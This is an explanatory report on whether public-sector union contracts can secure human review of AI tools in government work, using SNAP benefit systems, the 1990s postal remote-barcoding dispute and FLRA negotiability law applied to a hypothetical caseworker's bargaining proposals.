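# Labor agreements as a source of human oversight over AI in government work

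## How could a labor agreement control a government's use of AI?

A collective agreement is a binding contract between an employer and a union that sets the terms of work for a defined group of employees. Most of its articles deal with pay, hours, leave, discipline and job security. In the United States, these contracts are far more common in government than in business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 32.9% of public employees, or 7.3 million people, belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 5.9% in the private sector. Contracts cover more people than belong to unions, because a union bargains for everyone in the group it represents, including people who never joined. *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, reports that union contracts covered just over 8 million government workers, or 36.4%.

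Many of these employees do work that governments now partly automate, such as deciding who gets food aid or which reports of child neglect to investigate first. Some agreements therefore contain a human-in-the-loop clause, which requires a person to review, approve or guide an AI system's output. People disagree about whether such a clause gives the public an enforceable check on AI decisions or mainly keeps union members employed.

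### AI in the benefits office

States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, and several have started to use AI on its case files. Michigan's health department runs a tool called MiCARA on cases before staff approve them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reported in late 2026 that the tool performed 17,500 reviews within three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a review. State officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that gives potential errors a risk score, and West Virginia has bought the same technology.

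States have a financial reason to adopt AI quickly. Under a 2025 federal law, most states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6% will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs that the federal government used to cover in full. News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) pointed out that wrongly rejecting an eligible family does not count toward that rate. A state could therefore lower its error rate while turning away people who qualify. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked the state for evidence that its AI tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

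Some of the suspicion comes from an earlier Michigan system. From 2013, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS, which accused about 40,000 people of fraud in two years. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of those findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of automation in benefits programs, reports that most MiDAS decisions took effect without human review.

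Human decisions can't be assumed to be correct either. Ho and colleagues cite a federal measure under which states handled 34% of SNAP denials improperly in 2019 and 45% in 2023. The measure counts faulty procedure as well as wrong results, so it does not mean that 45% of rejected households were eligible. Still, these rates show that adding a person to the process guarantees very little by itself.

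### A caseworker and her contract

Suppose a caseworker named Ruth has the ordinary job of handling SNAP applications for a state agency. She interviews applicants, checks their pay stubs and proof of address, and approves or denies each claim. Her agency buys an AI tool that processes each file and recommends a decision, which appears on her screen beside a button to accept it.

Ruth's coworkers chose a union years ago, and the state labor board certified it as the only representative of the agency's eligibility staff. Every few years the union and the agency bargain over a new contract. The law determines which subjects the agency must discuss, and unions and employers often dispute whether technology is one of them. In this case the union wins a clause requiring a caseworker to review every recommended denial before the agency mails the notice. The parties could put it in the main contract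 or in a side letter, a signed supplement that usually deals with one subject.

Six months later the backlog has grown, and a supervisor starts sending out denials in batches without anyone opening the files. Ruth tells her steward, the coworker who handles complaints for the union, and the union files a grievance, a written claim that the employer broke the agreement. Managers at successive levels can settle it. If they don't, the union can take the dispute to grievance arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral person decides whether an existing agreement was broken and what the remedy is. The arbitrator hears witnesses, studies the clause and may order the agency to resume the reviews.

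The outcome of that hearing depends on the clause's wording. If the clause required only that staff "remain involved" in eligibility decisions, the agency could argue that a supervisor who approves a batch of 200 is involved. If the contract had no clause on the subject, there might be no case, even if the tool had wrongly rejected many families. The union, not Ruth, normally decides whether a grievance goes to arbitration, and it may drop one that looks weak or expensive.

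If the agency had refused the review clause and contract talks had stalled, some laws would have sent the dispute to interest arbitration, in which a neutral person or board hears both sides and sets the terms they could not settle. An interest arbitrator could in principle impose a review clause on an unwilling agency, if the law allows that subject to go to arbitration. A grievance arbitrator can only apply the contract the parties have already signed.

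If the agency refuses to bargain at all over a subject that the law requires it to discuss, the union can take the refusal to the labor board. The refusal is an unfair labor practice, which breaches labor law rather than the contract. The board might order the agency to bargain, but the agency can bargain in good faith and still reject a review clause.

Many agreements also set up a labor-management committee that discusses issues but usually has no power to decide them. For example, Pennsylvania's 2025 arrangement with a state workers' union includes a worker board on generative AI.

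### Decisions about employees and decisions about the public

Ruth's agency could use AI in decisions about its employees or about the public. It could use software to schedule her shifts, count her keystrokes, score her accuracy or pick out staff for discipline. The tool that recommends denying applicants affects the public, as do systems that choose which buildings to inspect or estimate the danger to a child.

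In its advice to states, the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, a research center at Harvard Law School, discusses automated hiring, firing and pay as a matter for employment and privacy law. Its advice on AI in benefits, traffic management and policing is mainly about procurement, the rules under which a government buys technology. For example, it suggests joint labor-management committees that would let public employees take part in the initial purchasing decision.

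Unions have an obvious claim to bargain over how software treats their members, but their claim over how it treats people applying for benefits is harder to establish. A contract can strongly limit employee surveillance without covering benefit decisions. If a union's summary of its new contract mentions "AI protections", readers may need to check whether these cover workers, applicants or both.

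In practice, terms about working conditions can also protect applicants, and some of the most useful ones may never mention applicants at all. If the agency expects Ruth to clear 60 recommended denials in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each if she takes no breaks. That quota is a working condition, but it also determines whether anyone will notice that the tool counted a pay stub twice. Similarly, a rule against punishing Ruth for rejecting a recommendation protects her job, but without it she may learn to click "accept" regardless of what she finds.

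### Why government is an unusual employer

A private firm that treats its customers badly may lose them, but a SNAP applicant has no other agency to turn to. The law determines what the agency owes her, and a contract between the agency and its staff cannot bargain that away. Elected officials are on the employer's side in bargaining, and they answer to voters for both the service and its cost. In *Bargaining*, a chapter on Canada's federal public service, Rootham calls politics the most important difference between bargaining in government and in business.

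A public employees' union that wants a say over an AI tool usually cannot count on a lawful strike to get it. Public employees in the United States have a constitutional right to join a union but not to bargain or strike (Andrias, *Speaking Collectively*, 2024). Striking is a crime for federal employees and for employees of many states, and some states prohibit bargaining itself. *The Legal Landscape of Public Sector Strikes* (2025), a survey by the National Education Association (NEA), the teachers' union, found only 12 states where public strikes are not unlawful in themselves, and all 12 attach conditions. In Illinois, the conditions that NEA lists for school employees include failed mediation, ten days' notice, an expired contract and a vote to strike by three-fourths of the employees in the bargaining unit. Public employees do sometimes strike illegally.

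Interest arbitration, in which a neutral outsider settles the contract's terms, partly fills that gap. Nevada Policy, a free-market group that opposes public strikes, says in *Striking by Public Sector Unions* (2024) that Nevada's unions asked the legislature to trade the right to strike for arbitration because arbitration guarantees a contract. Arbitration might help with Ruth's clause, since few people would strike over a software review procedure, while an arbitrator can consider it alongside pay.

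Unlike a company, a government also writes the labor law it bargains under, so its legislature can shrink the list of subjects that unions may negotiate. *Public Sector Collective Bargaining, Majoritarianism, and Reform* (Rosenthal, 2013) lists Wisconsin and Indiana among the states whose legislators had recently done so. A review clause is therefore much less permanent than its binding language suggests.

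### Whom does the union represent?

Supporters of bargaining over AI point to what frontline staff can see. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief from the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-union research group, argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs. That claim is about workers' own jobs, but Ruth's position shows how staff could also spot errors that affect applicants. A family that the tool rejects sees only its own letter and may assume that the agency is right. Ruth sees dozens of files a week, so she can notice a run of odd denials caused by a faulty rule long before an auditor looks.

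DC 37, a New York City municipal union, makes this case for its members who handle SNAP and Medicaid applications. In *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez), an article in DC 37's magazine, the union's executive director states that a contractor's AI program incorrectly processed over 30,000 cases and that members worked overtime to fix the errors. The article offers no outside evidence for the figure. It also says DC 37 "draws the line" when AI threatens to replace union jobs. The union is plainly concerned about both errors and jobs, and neither motive is improper, since a union exists to represent the people in its bargaining unit. It has a legal duty to represent them fairly but no such duty to SNAP applicants.

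Critics think this is why unions should not shape public decisions. California Policy Center's *The Differences Between Public and Private Sector Unions* argues that closed-door negotiation with a special interest group subverts the democratic process. The objection is stronger for benefit decisions than for salaries, because the families whose claims are at issue take no part in the negotiations. Malin (2013), in *Does Public Employee Collective Bargaining Distort Democracy?*, replies that lawmakers have answered this complaint by giving employers more unilateral control, which he considers counterproductive at best. He would prefer that governments experiment with other forms of worker voice.

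When an agency has unilateral control over its use of AI, it often settles the details with a vendor. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people accused through MiDAS, told News From The States that private companies are "now basically writing regulations". Applicants have no say in those decisions either, and removing the union would not give them one.

Past strikes show no general rule about which side a union will take. Andrias recounts that San Francisco public housing workers struck in 1978 over mismanagement as well as wages, and that after receiving an offer they stayed on strike until the tenants' association had also achieved its goals. She also recounts that New York City's teachers struck to oppose community control of schools, in open conflict with the local civil rights movement. A union's motives don't reliably predict what a particular clause will do for the public.

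### Three tests for a contract term

The terms themselves are easier to judge. Three questions separate a clause that could protect Ruth's applicants from one that protects only Ruth:

1. Does the term reach decisions about the public?
2. Does the reviewer have the time, information and authority to change the result?
3. Who can complain of a breach, to whom, and with what remedy?

A ban on AI-related layoffs may be valuable to employees, but it doesn't control how an agency uses AI, because the agency can keep every caseworker and still let software decide the claims. Ruth's clause does limit that use, but only for denials. It wouldn't cover an approval for too low an amount, or a demand for more documents that leads an applicant to give up.

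Federal SNAP rules already allow only merit staff (civil servants hired under a merit system) to interview applicants or certify them for benefits. A study for the federal agency that runs SNAP took this to mean that a worker must make the final decision on every case, although Ho and colleagues note that the regulation does not use those words. In SNAP, then, a review clause may mainly give the union a way to enforce an existing duty. In a program with no such rule, the clause would also have to create the duty.

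Time is the easiest thing for an agency to take away from a reviewer. Nevada has worked with Google on a tool that analyzes unemployment appeals and recommends a decision, reportedly cutting the work from several hours to five minutes. State officials stress that a person reviews every decision. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor worried about how meaningful that review would be if staff under pressure to clear a backlog "just have to check a box".

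Ruth also needs to know why the tool recommended a denial. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, and the lawyer who sued over it told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". A caseworker there could have spent all afternoon on each file without being able to find the fault. If Ruth does find a fault, she needs the power to reverse the recommendation herself, which is much stronger than a right to add a comment for a supervisor.

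The largest gap between a labor contract and a public right is in who can complain. A rejected applicant can appeal to the state and has constitutional rights to due process, but she is not a party to the collective agreement and normally cannot file a grievance under it. If the union files one and wins, the arbitrator could order the agency to stop mailing denials in batches, and perhaps award caseworkers pay for the review work they lost. Reopening the denials already sent would be harder, because those families were never part of the case. Each family would probably have to file its own appeal before a deadline, without knowing that the agency had broken a promise to its staff.

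## How did public unions bargain over automation before AI?

Unions and governments were writing contract terms about machines long before anyone proposed a review clause like Ruth's. The usual form is a technological-change clause, which requires steps such as notice, retraining or job security when an employer introduces new technology. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, collected examples going back to the 1940s. Some early clauses let a union keep a new machine out altogether, a type of restriction that was more common in the mid-20th century. The clauses that AI agreements build on mostly let the employer choose the machine and deal with what happens to the staff.

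### The postal contract of 1990

One of the fuller examples is APWU's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (1990), a national contract between the US Postal Service and two unions, the American Postal Workers Union (APWU) and the National Association of Letter Carriers. It has an article on technological and mechanization changes, and APWU's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (1984) has one under the same title.

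The article required the Postal Service to inform the unions "no less than 90 days in advance" when it planned to buy and install major new equipment. A joint committee, with equal numbers from each side, then tried to resolve questions about the effect on employees. If questions remained a reasonable time after the equipment was running, the unions could take them to arbitration. This right to arbitration made the committee stronger than most, but its subject was the effect on employees.

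Any new jobs that the equipment created "shall be offered to present employees capable of being trained" for them. The Postal Service had to provide the training, normally up to 60 days on the job, and keep paying trainees their existing rate. If the equipment eliminated an employee's job and there was no other at the same grade, the employee kept the old pay rate as long as they kept applying for jobs at that grade.

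A separate article gave everyone in the regular workforce on September 15, 1978 lifetime protection against "any involuntary layoff or force reduction". Later hires earned it after six years of continuous service. The protection covered layoffs for any reason, including automation, but the Service could still move people to different work.

The limit on contracting out was weaker. The Service had to give "due consideration" to the public interest, cost, efficiency, equipment and staff qualifications. If a contract would significantly affect the unions' work, the Service also had to discuss the plan with them before making a final decision, but it could then go ahead. The unions later won a firmer limit. APWU's *Award* summarizes a decision by the arbitrator Stephen Goldberg, who held that under a newer memorandum the Service must keep work in house if that costs less and no other factor rules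 it out.

None of these terms let the unions refuse a machine. The contract reserved to management the "methods, means, and personnel" of postal operations, and the technological-change article states that its duties do not "abridge the right of the Employer to make such changes". If Ruth's contract had only terms like these, her agency would have to announce its AI tool three months ahead and could not lay off senior caseworkers because of it, but the agency could still let the tool deny claims by itself from the first day.

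### How common was each kind of clause?

Kresge gives no percentages, but she calls advance notice the most common of the terms that give a union rights over new technology. Terms on layoffs and severance are "commonly found", pay protection is also common, and many contracts require training. The most far-reaching terms give employees a part in choosing the technology. She quotes one example from a 1999 NEA report: "affected employees shall be involved in selection and implementation of technological changes".

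Her examples come from business as well as government, and she picked them to illustrate types of clause, so they can't show what share of public contracts had each type. She has since compiled an inventory of more than 500 contracts, according to Malone, who writes a newsletter for the news site Technical.ly.

Many of the government examples are modest. A 2013 American Federation of Government Employees contract provided extra training for "employees who demonstrate difficulty" with new technology. A 2014 National Association of Government Employees contract included a "Committee for Technological Change and Automation", which discussed retraining, career ladders, and health and safety. A contract for Massachusetts state engineers and scientists let them turn off GPS tracking at lunch.

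Federal patent examiners bargained over a tool that was more directly involved in a public decision. In 1990 the Patent and Trademark Office introduced computerized searching of US patents for one group of examiners, and a settlement later required it to negotiate with their union over "impact and implementation". Such impact bargaining covers how an employer carries out a decision and how it affects employees, but not the decision itself. FLRA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Patent and Trademark Office*, a record from the federal labor relations agency, lists the subjects on which the two sides could not agree. Most concern working conditions, such as training and health and safety, but they also include problem reporting and support for updates. Those two also mattered outside the office, because an examiner with a faulty search tool may miss an earlier patent.

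### The fight over remote encoding

The postal clauses got a much harder test in the 1990s, over a job that existed only because machines read badly.

The Postal Service had been automating its letter sorting since 1982. Optical readers scanned each address so that the equipment could print a barcode, which other machines used to sort the letter. The readers could not read billions of addresses. For those, the system sent an image of the envelope over telephone lines to an off-site center, where an operator typed in enough of the address for the equipment to produce a barcode. This process was called remote barcoding, and the sites became known as remote encoding centers.

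In November 1990 the clerks' and carriers' unions filed national grievances against a plan to give this work to private firms. According to *Postal Service* (1995), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Service decided in July 1991 to contract out all of the work, expecting to save $4.3 billion over 15 years. Managers reasoned that the operators would never touch the mail, that much of the work would be part-time, and that better optical readers would eventually make the operators unnecessary. Contractors were already running two test sites, and eight firms won contracts for 17 more. In late 1992, with the grievances unresolved, the Service paused further expansion.

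On May 20, 1993, the arbitrator upheld the Postal Service's right to contract out, according to GAO, but required it to offer the jobs first to current employees who were interested and capable of being trained. The headline of the Roanoke Times' *Ruling Says Postal Service Can't Contract Bar-Coding* (1993) overstates the result. The job-offer requirement closely follows the sentence about new jobs in the technological-change article. It didn't extend to new postal hires, and officials believed they could have complied by running a few sites with postal employees and contracting out the rest.

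On November 2, 1993, the Service and APWU went much further, agreeing that postal employees would do all the remote barcoding. Career employees would work 30% of the hours, and lower-paid "transitional" employees with limited benefits would work the other 70%. According to GAO, the Service agreed because it was unsure how to apply the ruling and wanted better relations with the union. The clause had given the union leverage, but bringing in all of the jobs took a voluntary agreement.

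*USPS Remote Bar Coding*, a statement from the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, calls this the largest amount of work "contracted-in" in APWU's history. But the Roanoke Times reported that the deal would end the contracts of Orkand, a firm with 1,200 workers in Virginia, although the Service would probably hire some of them.

By October 1995 the Service had converted nine of the 19 contractor sites and expected to convert the rest by December 1996, according to GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding*. It planned to run up to 75 centers eventually. GAO estimated that they would need the equivalent of at least 17,000 operators at full volume.

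### What did the settlement buy?

Barcoding in house cost more than contracting the work out. GAO calculated that between July 1994 and March 1995, postal centers spent $28.18 to process 1,000 images, 6% more than the $26.61 contractors spent. It expected the gap to reach about 14%, or $86 million a year, once career employees were working their full 30% of the hours. APWU objected that the postal centers were just starting up. GAO had already excluded each center's first 12 weeks, and the postal centers still cost 3.8% more when it looked only at the last four accounting periods. Goldberg's later rule would not have protected this work on cost grounds, because contractors were cheaper.

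The Service also hoped the experiment would improve labor relations. Its vice president for labor relations told GAO that he no longer believed it would. The union's president disagreed and said the two sides were building a new relationship from the "ground up".

GAO could not compare the error rates of the two workforces, so it was unclear whether more accurate mail justified the higher price. Contractors paid a penalty if their errors exceeded 3%. Bringing the work in house removed that penalty, at least for a while. Postal centers had similar accuracy standards, but the program that measured contractors' errors was not yet running there, and the Service and the unions were still negotiating over how to monitor operators' accuracy.

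Speed was easier to measure. The Service expected 650 images an hour from its operators, or one every five and a half seconds.

### Public employees correcting a machine

The technological-change article settled who would get new jobs. Nobody wrote it as a form of oversight, but as a side effect, public employees spent years supplying the addresses that a machine had failed to read. People stayed in the process because the optical readers were weak, and contractors used human operators too. The contract only influenced who employed the operators, so it wasn't really an early human-in-the-loop clause.

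The operators also could not see some of the machine's mistakes, because they received only the images it could not read. If the machine misread a 3 as an 8 and accepted the result, the letter could travel on with the wrong barcode and no operator would see it. Ruth would be in the same position if her agency's tool sent her only the applications it could not classify. She might decide all of them correctly and never learn about a family that the tool had rejected with confidence.

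Labor contracts still include clauses about who gets new work. In the private sector, the 2023 Teamsters contract with UPS gives union members any new work that technology creates in place of their own, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, a Center for American Progress report. Such a clause helps the public only while the employer still needs people to do the work.

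### When the machines improved

In 1991 the Postal Service expected better recognition software to phase out remote barcoding. By 1995 it expected to use remote barcoding more, with no end date, but it was also trying to reduce the share of letters that needed a person. The Remote Computer Reader used the same basic technology as the optical readers but had more time to work on each image. The Postal Service argued for funding the device as a way to reduce the number of encoding operators.

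GAO expected the new reader to cut the number of letters that operators keyed by about 25%, from 31 billion a year to 23 billion. Its estimate of 17,000 operators already assumed that cut. Without it, the Postal Service would have needed almost 6,000 more operators at the same rate of work. In later decades the Service closed most of the centers as software became better at reading handwriting. The job did not disappear entirely, and APWU's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2018) still lists a memorandum on career employees in remote encoding centers.

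The technological-change article protected employees' pay and their claim to new jobs, but it gave the union no way to stop this decline, because the Service remained free to install a better reader. The staffing deal probably made reductions easier, because transitional employees were to work most of the hours and the Service could send them home without notice when there was nothing to key. The clause also did not bind the Service's customers. About four years after the ruling, the AFL-CIO complained that firms in two Mexican border cities were selling the same encoding service to American mailers with the apparent knowledge and support of the Postal Service.

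Even so, automation did not shrink the postal workforce in those years. GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding* (1995) found that the number of employees rose 9.5% between April 1993 and November 1995. There were still fewer career employees than in 1989, but 44,000 more noncareer employees. An employer could honor a no-layoff clause for its regular workforce while hiring other kinds of staff.

### Nothing about accuracy

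These older clauses gave unions very little control over whether automated decisions were correct. The postal article required notice of a new machine, but not disclosure of how often it misread addresses. It did not say when the machine had to pass a letter to a person, or let an operator recall a letter the machine had already processed. It also gave no role to customers whose letters went to the wrong city.

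The omission was tolerable for mail because a misread address usually delays a letter, and the carrier may notice the mistake. But when a family loses food aid because a tool misread a pay stub, nobody in a role like the carrier's can catch the error.

The same postal contract did set a demanding procedure for testing new standards, but only for the pace of work. Before imposing a national time standard, the Service had to try it in one or more installations and notify the unions. The unions could run their own study for up to 150 days, inspect the technical data behind the standard and challenge the standard before an arbitrator. If the arbitrator found it unfair, the Service had to fix the problem before using it. Ruth's union could ask for a similar procedure for an AI tool, with a trial in a few offices and a right to check the tool's denials against the original files before the agency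 used it statewide.

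## What must a government employer bargain over when it adopts AI?

A union can ask a state agency to try out an AI tool before using it statewide, but the agency might not have to discuss the request. Labor law sorts subjects into three classes. An employer must bargain over a mandatory subject if the union asks, and may choose whether to bargain over a permissive one. The two sides may not bargain over a prohibited subject, even if both want an agreement. A dispute over an AI clause therefore often starts with which class the clause belongs to, which depends on which government is the employer.

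### How federal law divides the subjects

Most federal agencies bargain under the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statute, and its most important provision for AI is section 7106 of title 5 of the US Code. Disputes over that section go to the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), an independent agency. FLRA's *Guide to Negotiability Under the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statute* (2026) is the best overview of its case law. The September edition is the first update since 2013, according to FLRA (2026). The guide isn't legally binding, and FLRA warns in it that the case law keeps changing.

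Section 7106(a) reserves 19 kinds of decision to management. They include setting the budget, protecting internal security, assigning work, disciplining employees and contracting work out. An agency cannot sign a term that affects one of these rights unless the term fits an exception. Section 7106(b) contains the main ones:

- **Matters the agency may choose to bargain over.** These include the numbers, types and grades of employees assigned to a task and, in the words of FLRA's *The Statute*, the "technology, methods, and means of performing work". They are permissive subjects.
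- **Procedures** that managers will follow when they use their reserved rights. These are mandatory.
- **Appropriate arrangements** for employees whom a management decision harms. These are also mandatory.

The categories overlap. If a clause about technology also counts as a procedure or an appropriate arrangement, the agency must bargain over it. The inclusion of "technology" on the permissive list therefore gives the agency a strong opening argument against bargaining, but not a conclusive one.

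When an agency refuses to discuss a proposal, the union can file a negotiability appeal, asking the FLRA to decide whether the proposal falls within the duty to bargain. The FLRA considers only the management rights that the agency raises, so it could reach different results on similar clauses. If the agency does have to bargain and the talks stall, the Federal Service Impasses Panel can impose terms. These procedures apply only if the statute still covers the agency, and President Trump removed many agencies from it by executive order in 2025.

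Ruth works for a state, so the federal statute doesn't cover her. To see how the statute works, suppose a federal agency ran her benefits program and employed her in the same job.

### Is the change big enough?

A federal agency must give the union notice and a chance to bargain before changing employees' working conditions, but only if the effect of the change is more than trivial (*de minimis*). In judging this, the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) looks mainly at the nature and extent of the effects that are visible or reasonably foreseeable, and the number of employees affected is not decisive.

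In 2020 the FLRA raised this threshold, so that agencies had to bargain only over changes with a "substantial impact". A federal appeals court rejected the new test two years later because the FLRA had not adequately explained it, according to Justia's summary of *American Federation of Government Employees v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (2022).

The FLRA confirmed the lower threshold in June 2026, in a case about the messaging program Skype. FLRA's *Social Security Administration, Baltimore, Maryland (Respondent) and American Federation of Government Employees* (2026) concerned a supervisor's memo from January 2020, which the union had no chance to bargain over. The memo told employees to keep an accurate Skype status in the office, as they already had to do when teleworking. The FLRA found no violation, because employees had long followed the rule informally and the software updated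 their status automatically. One case manager who had set hers to "do not disturb" was suspended, but she had also ignored calls, emails and meetings. Anne Wagner, a dissenting member, thought that discipline based even partly on the new rule showed that the change was more than trivial.

An agency could use this ruling to defend an AI tool that only adds a recommendation to a screen. It could also cite an earlier decision, which the FLRA discussed in the Skype case, about a new call-routing system at the Social Security Administration. Employees had to answer each call or switch their status to do other work, and the FLRA found this effect trivial too. In another 2026 case, described in the FLRA's *Case Digest* (2026), an arbitrator found that a new duty to enter personal information, including Social Security numbers, in outside computer systems also had only a trivial effect.

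Ruth's union would have a better case if the tool changed her workload. In 2016 the FLRA found that a change at a Social Security office was more than trivial because it increased workloads and gave employees new duties. Having to check 60 recommended denials a day would probably also count as more than trivial.

But the test measures effects on employees. Suppose a software update doubled the tool's wrong denials without changing Ruth's duties, her quota or her risk of discipline. Hundreds of families might lose food aid, yet the agency could argue that it had no duty to bargain over the update. The union would need to point to an effect on employees, such as angry phone calls or hours spent correcting cases.

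The Skype decision also came more than six years after the memo, long enough for an agency to replace an AI tool several times. And a majority of the FLRA said it was "not opposed to revisiting" the standard in a future case, which could bring back a higher threshold.

### When is a proposal about technology or methods?

Once a change is large enough, the dispute turns to the union's proposals. An agency may rely on an exception for the technology of performing work, which the FLRA defines as the technical method an agency uses to accomplish or further its work. The agency must show how the technology relates to its work and how the union's proposal would interfere with its purpose in adopting the technology. Proposals that would require managers to give employees specific equipment have failed on this ground.

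A "method" is how an agency does its work, and a "means" is what it uses to do it, such as a tool, a policy or a person. The test for these has two parts:

1. Is there a direct or integral relationship between the method or means and the agency's mission?
2. Would the proposal directly interfere with the mission-related purpose for which the agency adopted it?

If both answers are yes, the agency can decline to bargain. The tool only has to make the desired result more likely. It doesn't have to be indispensable, or even especially important. An AI system that processes benefit claims would easily meet the first part.

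The second part takes more effort, as a dispute between the State Department and its passport specialists shows. When applicants refused to give a Social Security number, specialists had to ask them to read some legal information on the back of the form. The union proposed that specialists instead explain why the number was necessary or ask whether the applicant knew the requirements. In FLRA's *National Federation of Federal Employees, International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers* (2016), the department argued that its procedure helped identify fraud. It never explained why the union's alternatives would be worse, so it had to bargain over them.

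An agency's stated purpose for its AI could therefore affect what it must negotiate. If it bought the tool to process claims without a caseworker, a rule requiring caseworker review would defeat that purpose. If officials have assured the public that the tool only advises staff and that a person makes each decision, as Nevada officials have about unemployment appeals, they will find it harder to argue that a review rule interferes with the tool's intended use.

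### Procedures and appropriate arrangements

The most promising route to a mandatory AI clause is often to call it a procedure. FLRA decisions have accepted these examples, among others:

- advance notice of an agency action
- an advisory committee with union members, if it isn't an integral part of management's decision-making
- a requirement to keep certain records or show them to employees
- notice and a chance to respond before the agency imposes discipline.

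A term stops being a procedure when it controls the decision itself. Proposals have failed because they made a management right depend on employee or union agreement, delayed an action necessary for the agency to function, or restricted management based on a study's results.

The last of these is a problem for the kind of trial Ruth's union might borrow from the postal contract. The agency might have to discuss how it will notify staff of a pilot program and share the records, but it could probably refuse to discuss a rule that keeps the tool out of use until the error rate falls below 2%.

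If a proposal is not a procedure, the union can still argue that it is an appropriate arrangement. The union must first identify a foreseeable, not merely speculative, harm to employees that results from a management decision. The proposal must also be tailored to the employees who suffer that harm, although it can cover a wider group when no one can tell in advance who they will be. The FLRA then weighs the benefit to employees against the burden on management. If the burden is greater, the proposal "excessively interferes" with management's rights, and the agency doesn't have to bargain over it as an arrangement.

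Only harms and benefits to employees count in that balance, so applicants' interests don't count in their own right. A union that wants a check on wrongful denials has to describe it as relief for caseworkers, even if hungry families have far more at stake.

The balance is also hard to predict. In 2024 a union of Social Security employees proposed guaranteeing them a minimum amount of time each day and week to adjudicate claims while offices were open to the public. The FLRA found that this guarantee excessively interfered with the right to assign work, according to the FLRA's *Case Digest* (2024). In 2011 it had reached the opposite result on a similar proposal because the employees in that case had shown benefits that outweighed the burden.

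### Four proposals for one AI tool

Suppose the agency announces a tool that will recommend denials, and eventually issue some by itself. Ruth's union makes four proposals:

1. A caseworker must approve every denial the AI recommends before it takes effect.
2. The agency must give the union 45 days' notice before it introduces or substantially changes the tool.
3. A joint committee will review reports of the tool's errors.
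4. The agency will not discipline anyone for overriding the tool in good faith.

The FLRA does not appear to have ruled on AI proposals like these. The analysis below applies its published tests, but the outcome of a real case would depend on the proposal's exact wording and each side's arguments.

A proposal to require caseworker approval would probably be a permissive subject of bargaining. It would dictate which duty the agency assigns and to whom, so it affects the right to assign work. It also concerns how the agency decides claims, which is a method of performing work. If the agency wants the tool to issue denials without staff, requiring approval would directly interfere with that purpose. The union might call the clause a procedure, but the agency would answer that it makes a management decision depend on an employee's agreement.

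The union's best argument might be that requiring caseworkers to approve denials is an appropriate arrangement, because caseworkers may have to face the families whom the tool wrongly rejects, redo the cases and take the blame. The agency could reply that narrower measures, such as extra time for corrections, would address those harms without giving caseworkers control over every denial. The 2024 decision on adjudication time would help the agency, since the union in that case had asked only for guaranteed hours.

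A union can benefit from having its clause classed as permissive. Without an exception, a clause that affects the right to assign work is prohibited, and even a sympathetic agency could not sign it. If the clause also concerns methods or means, the agency may lawfully agree to it. The union might therefore argue that its clause concerns methods or means, even though that classification lets the agency refuse to discuss it.

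**Forty-five days' notice** is the easiest of the four proposals to classify, because advance notice is on the FLRA's list of procedures. The agency would have to bargain over it but wouldn't have to accept 45 days. It might object that a fixed delay could stop it from repairing a security flaw or responding to an emergency. An exception for urgent changes would weaken that objection. Like the postal unions' 90 days, the notice would give the union time to respond but no veto.

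Whether the agency must bargain over the error committee depends on the committee's powers. If members only read reports and make recommendations, the committee looks like the advisory committees that the FLRA has treated as procedures. If the agency needed the committee's approval to keep using the tool, the committee would be part of management's decision, and the agency could object.

The right to see the reports also has some support. The FLRA held in 1993 that a requirement to give the patent examiners' union detailed reports of certain employee errors was a procedure. An agency might argue that a machine's errors have less to do with working conditions than employees' errors do, but the union could reply that its members have to correct the machine's errors. The union would help its case by asking specifically for reports on overturned denials, the staff time spent correcting them and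 any discipline that followed.

**No discipline for good-faith overrides.** This proposal has the closest precedent, which went against the union. The passport specialists used an electronic system that checked applicants' details against Social Security data and sometimes returned a false "match". Their union proposed that specialists face no negative consequences if they issued a fraudulent passport partly because of such an error. The FLRA held that the agency did not have to bargain over the proposal because it excessively interfered with the agency's right to discipline employees.

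The decision emphasized the breadth of the passport proposal, which would have protected a specialist even if other mistakes had contributed and had no exception for serious cases. Ruth's clause is narrower because she would lose its protection if she acted in bad faith. It also protects people who question the machine, while the passport proposal would have protected those who had relied on it. The union could argue that these differences matter, but the FLRA has repeatedly rejected terms that grant immunity from discipline for specified conduct.

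If the clause did fail, it would be prohibited rather than permissive, because discipline is a reserved right and the clause would fit no exception. The agency could not lawfully agree to it, even if managers supported it. If its negotiators signed it anyway, the agency's head could strike it as contrary to law.

A union could get part of the same protection by asking for procedures such as notice of proposed discipline, a chance to respond, and access to the record of what the tool recommended and why Ruth disagreed. The American Federation of Government Employees' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* has a similar model clause, which would require an agency to disclose AI-augmented evidence to an employee before proposing discipline. These procedures would help Ruth defend herself afterwards, though she might still hesitate to override the tool.

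### What an agency can refuse to discuss

If this analysis is right, the agency must bargain over telling the union about the tool and, probably, over letting a committee read about its mistakes. The terms closest to human oversight are most at risk, because the agency can decline to bargain over whether a person must approve denials and may be forbidden to promise that caseworkers can override the tool without punishment.

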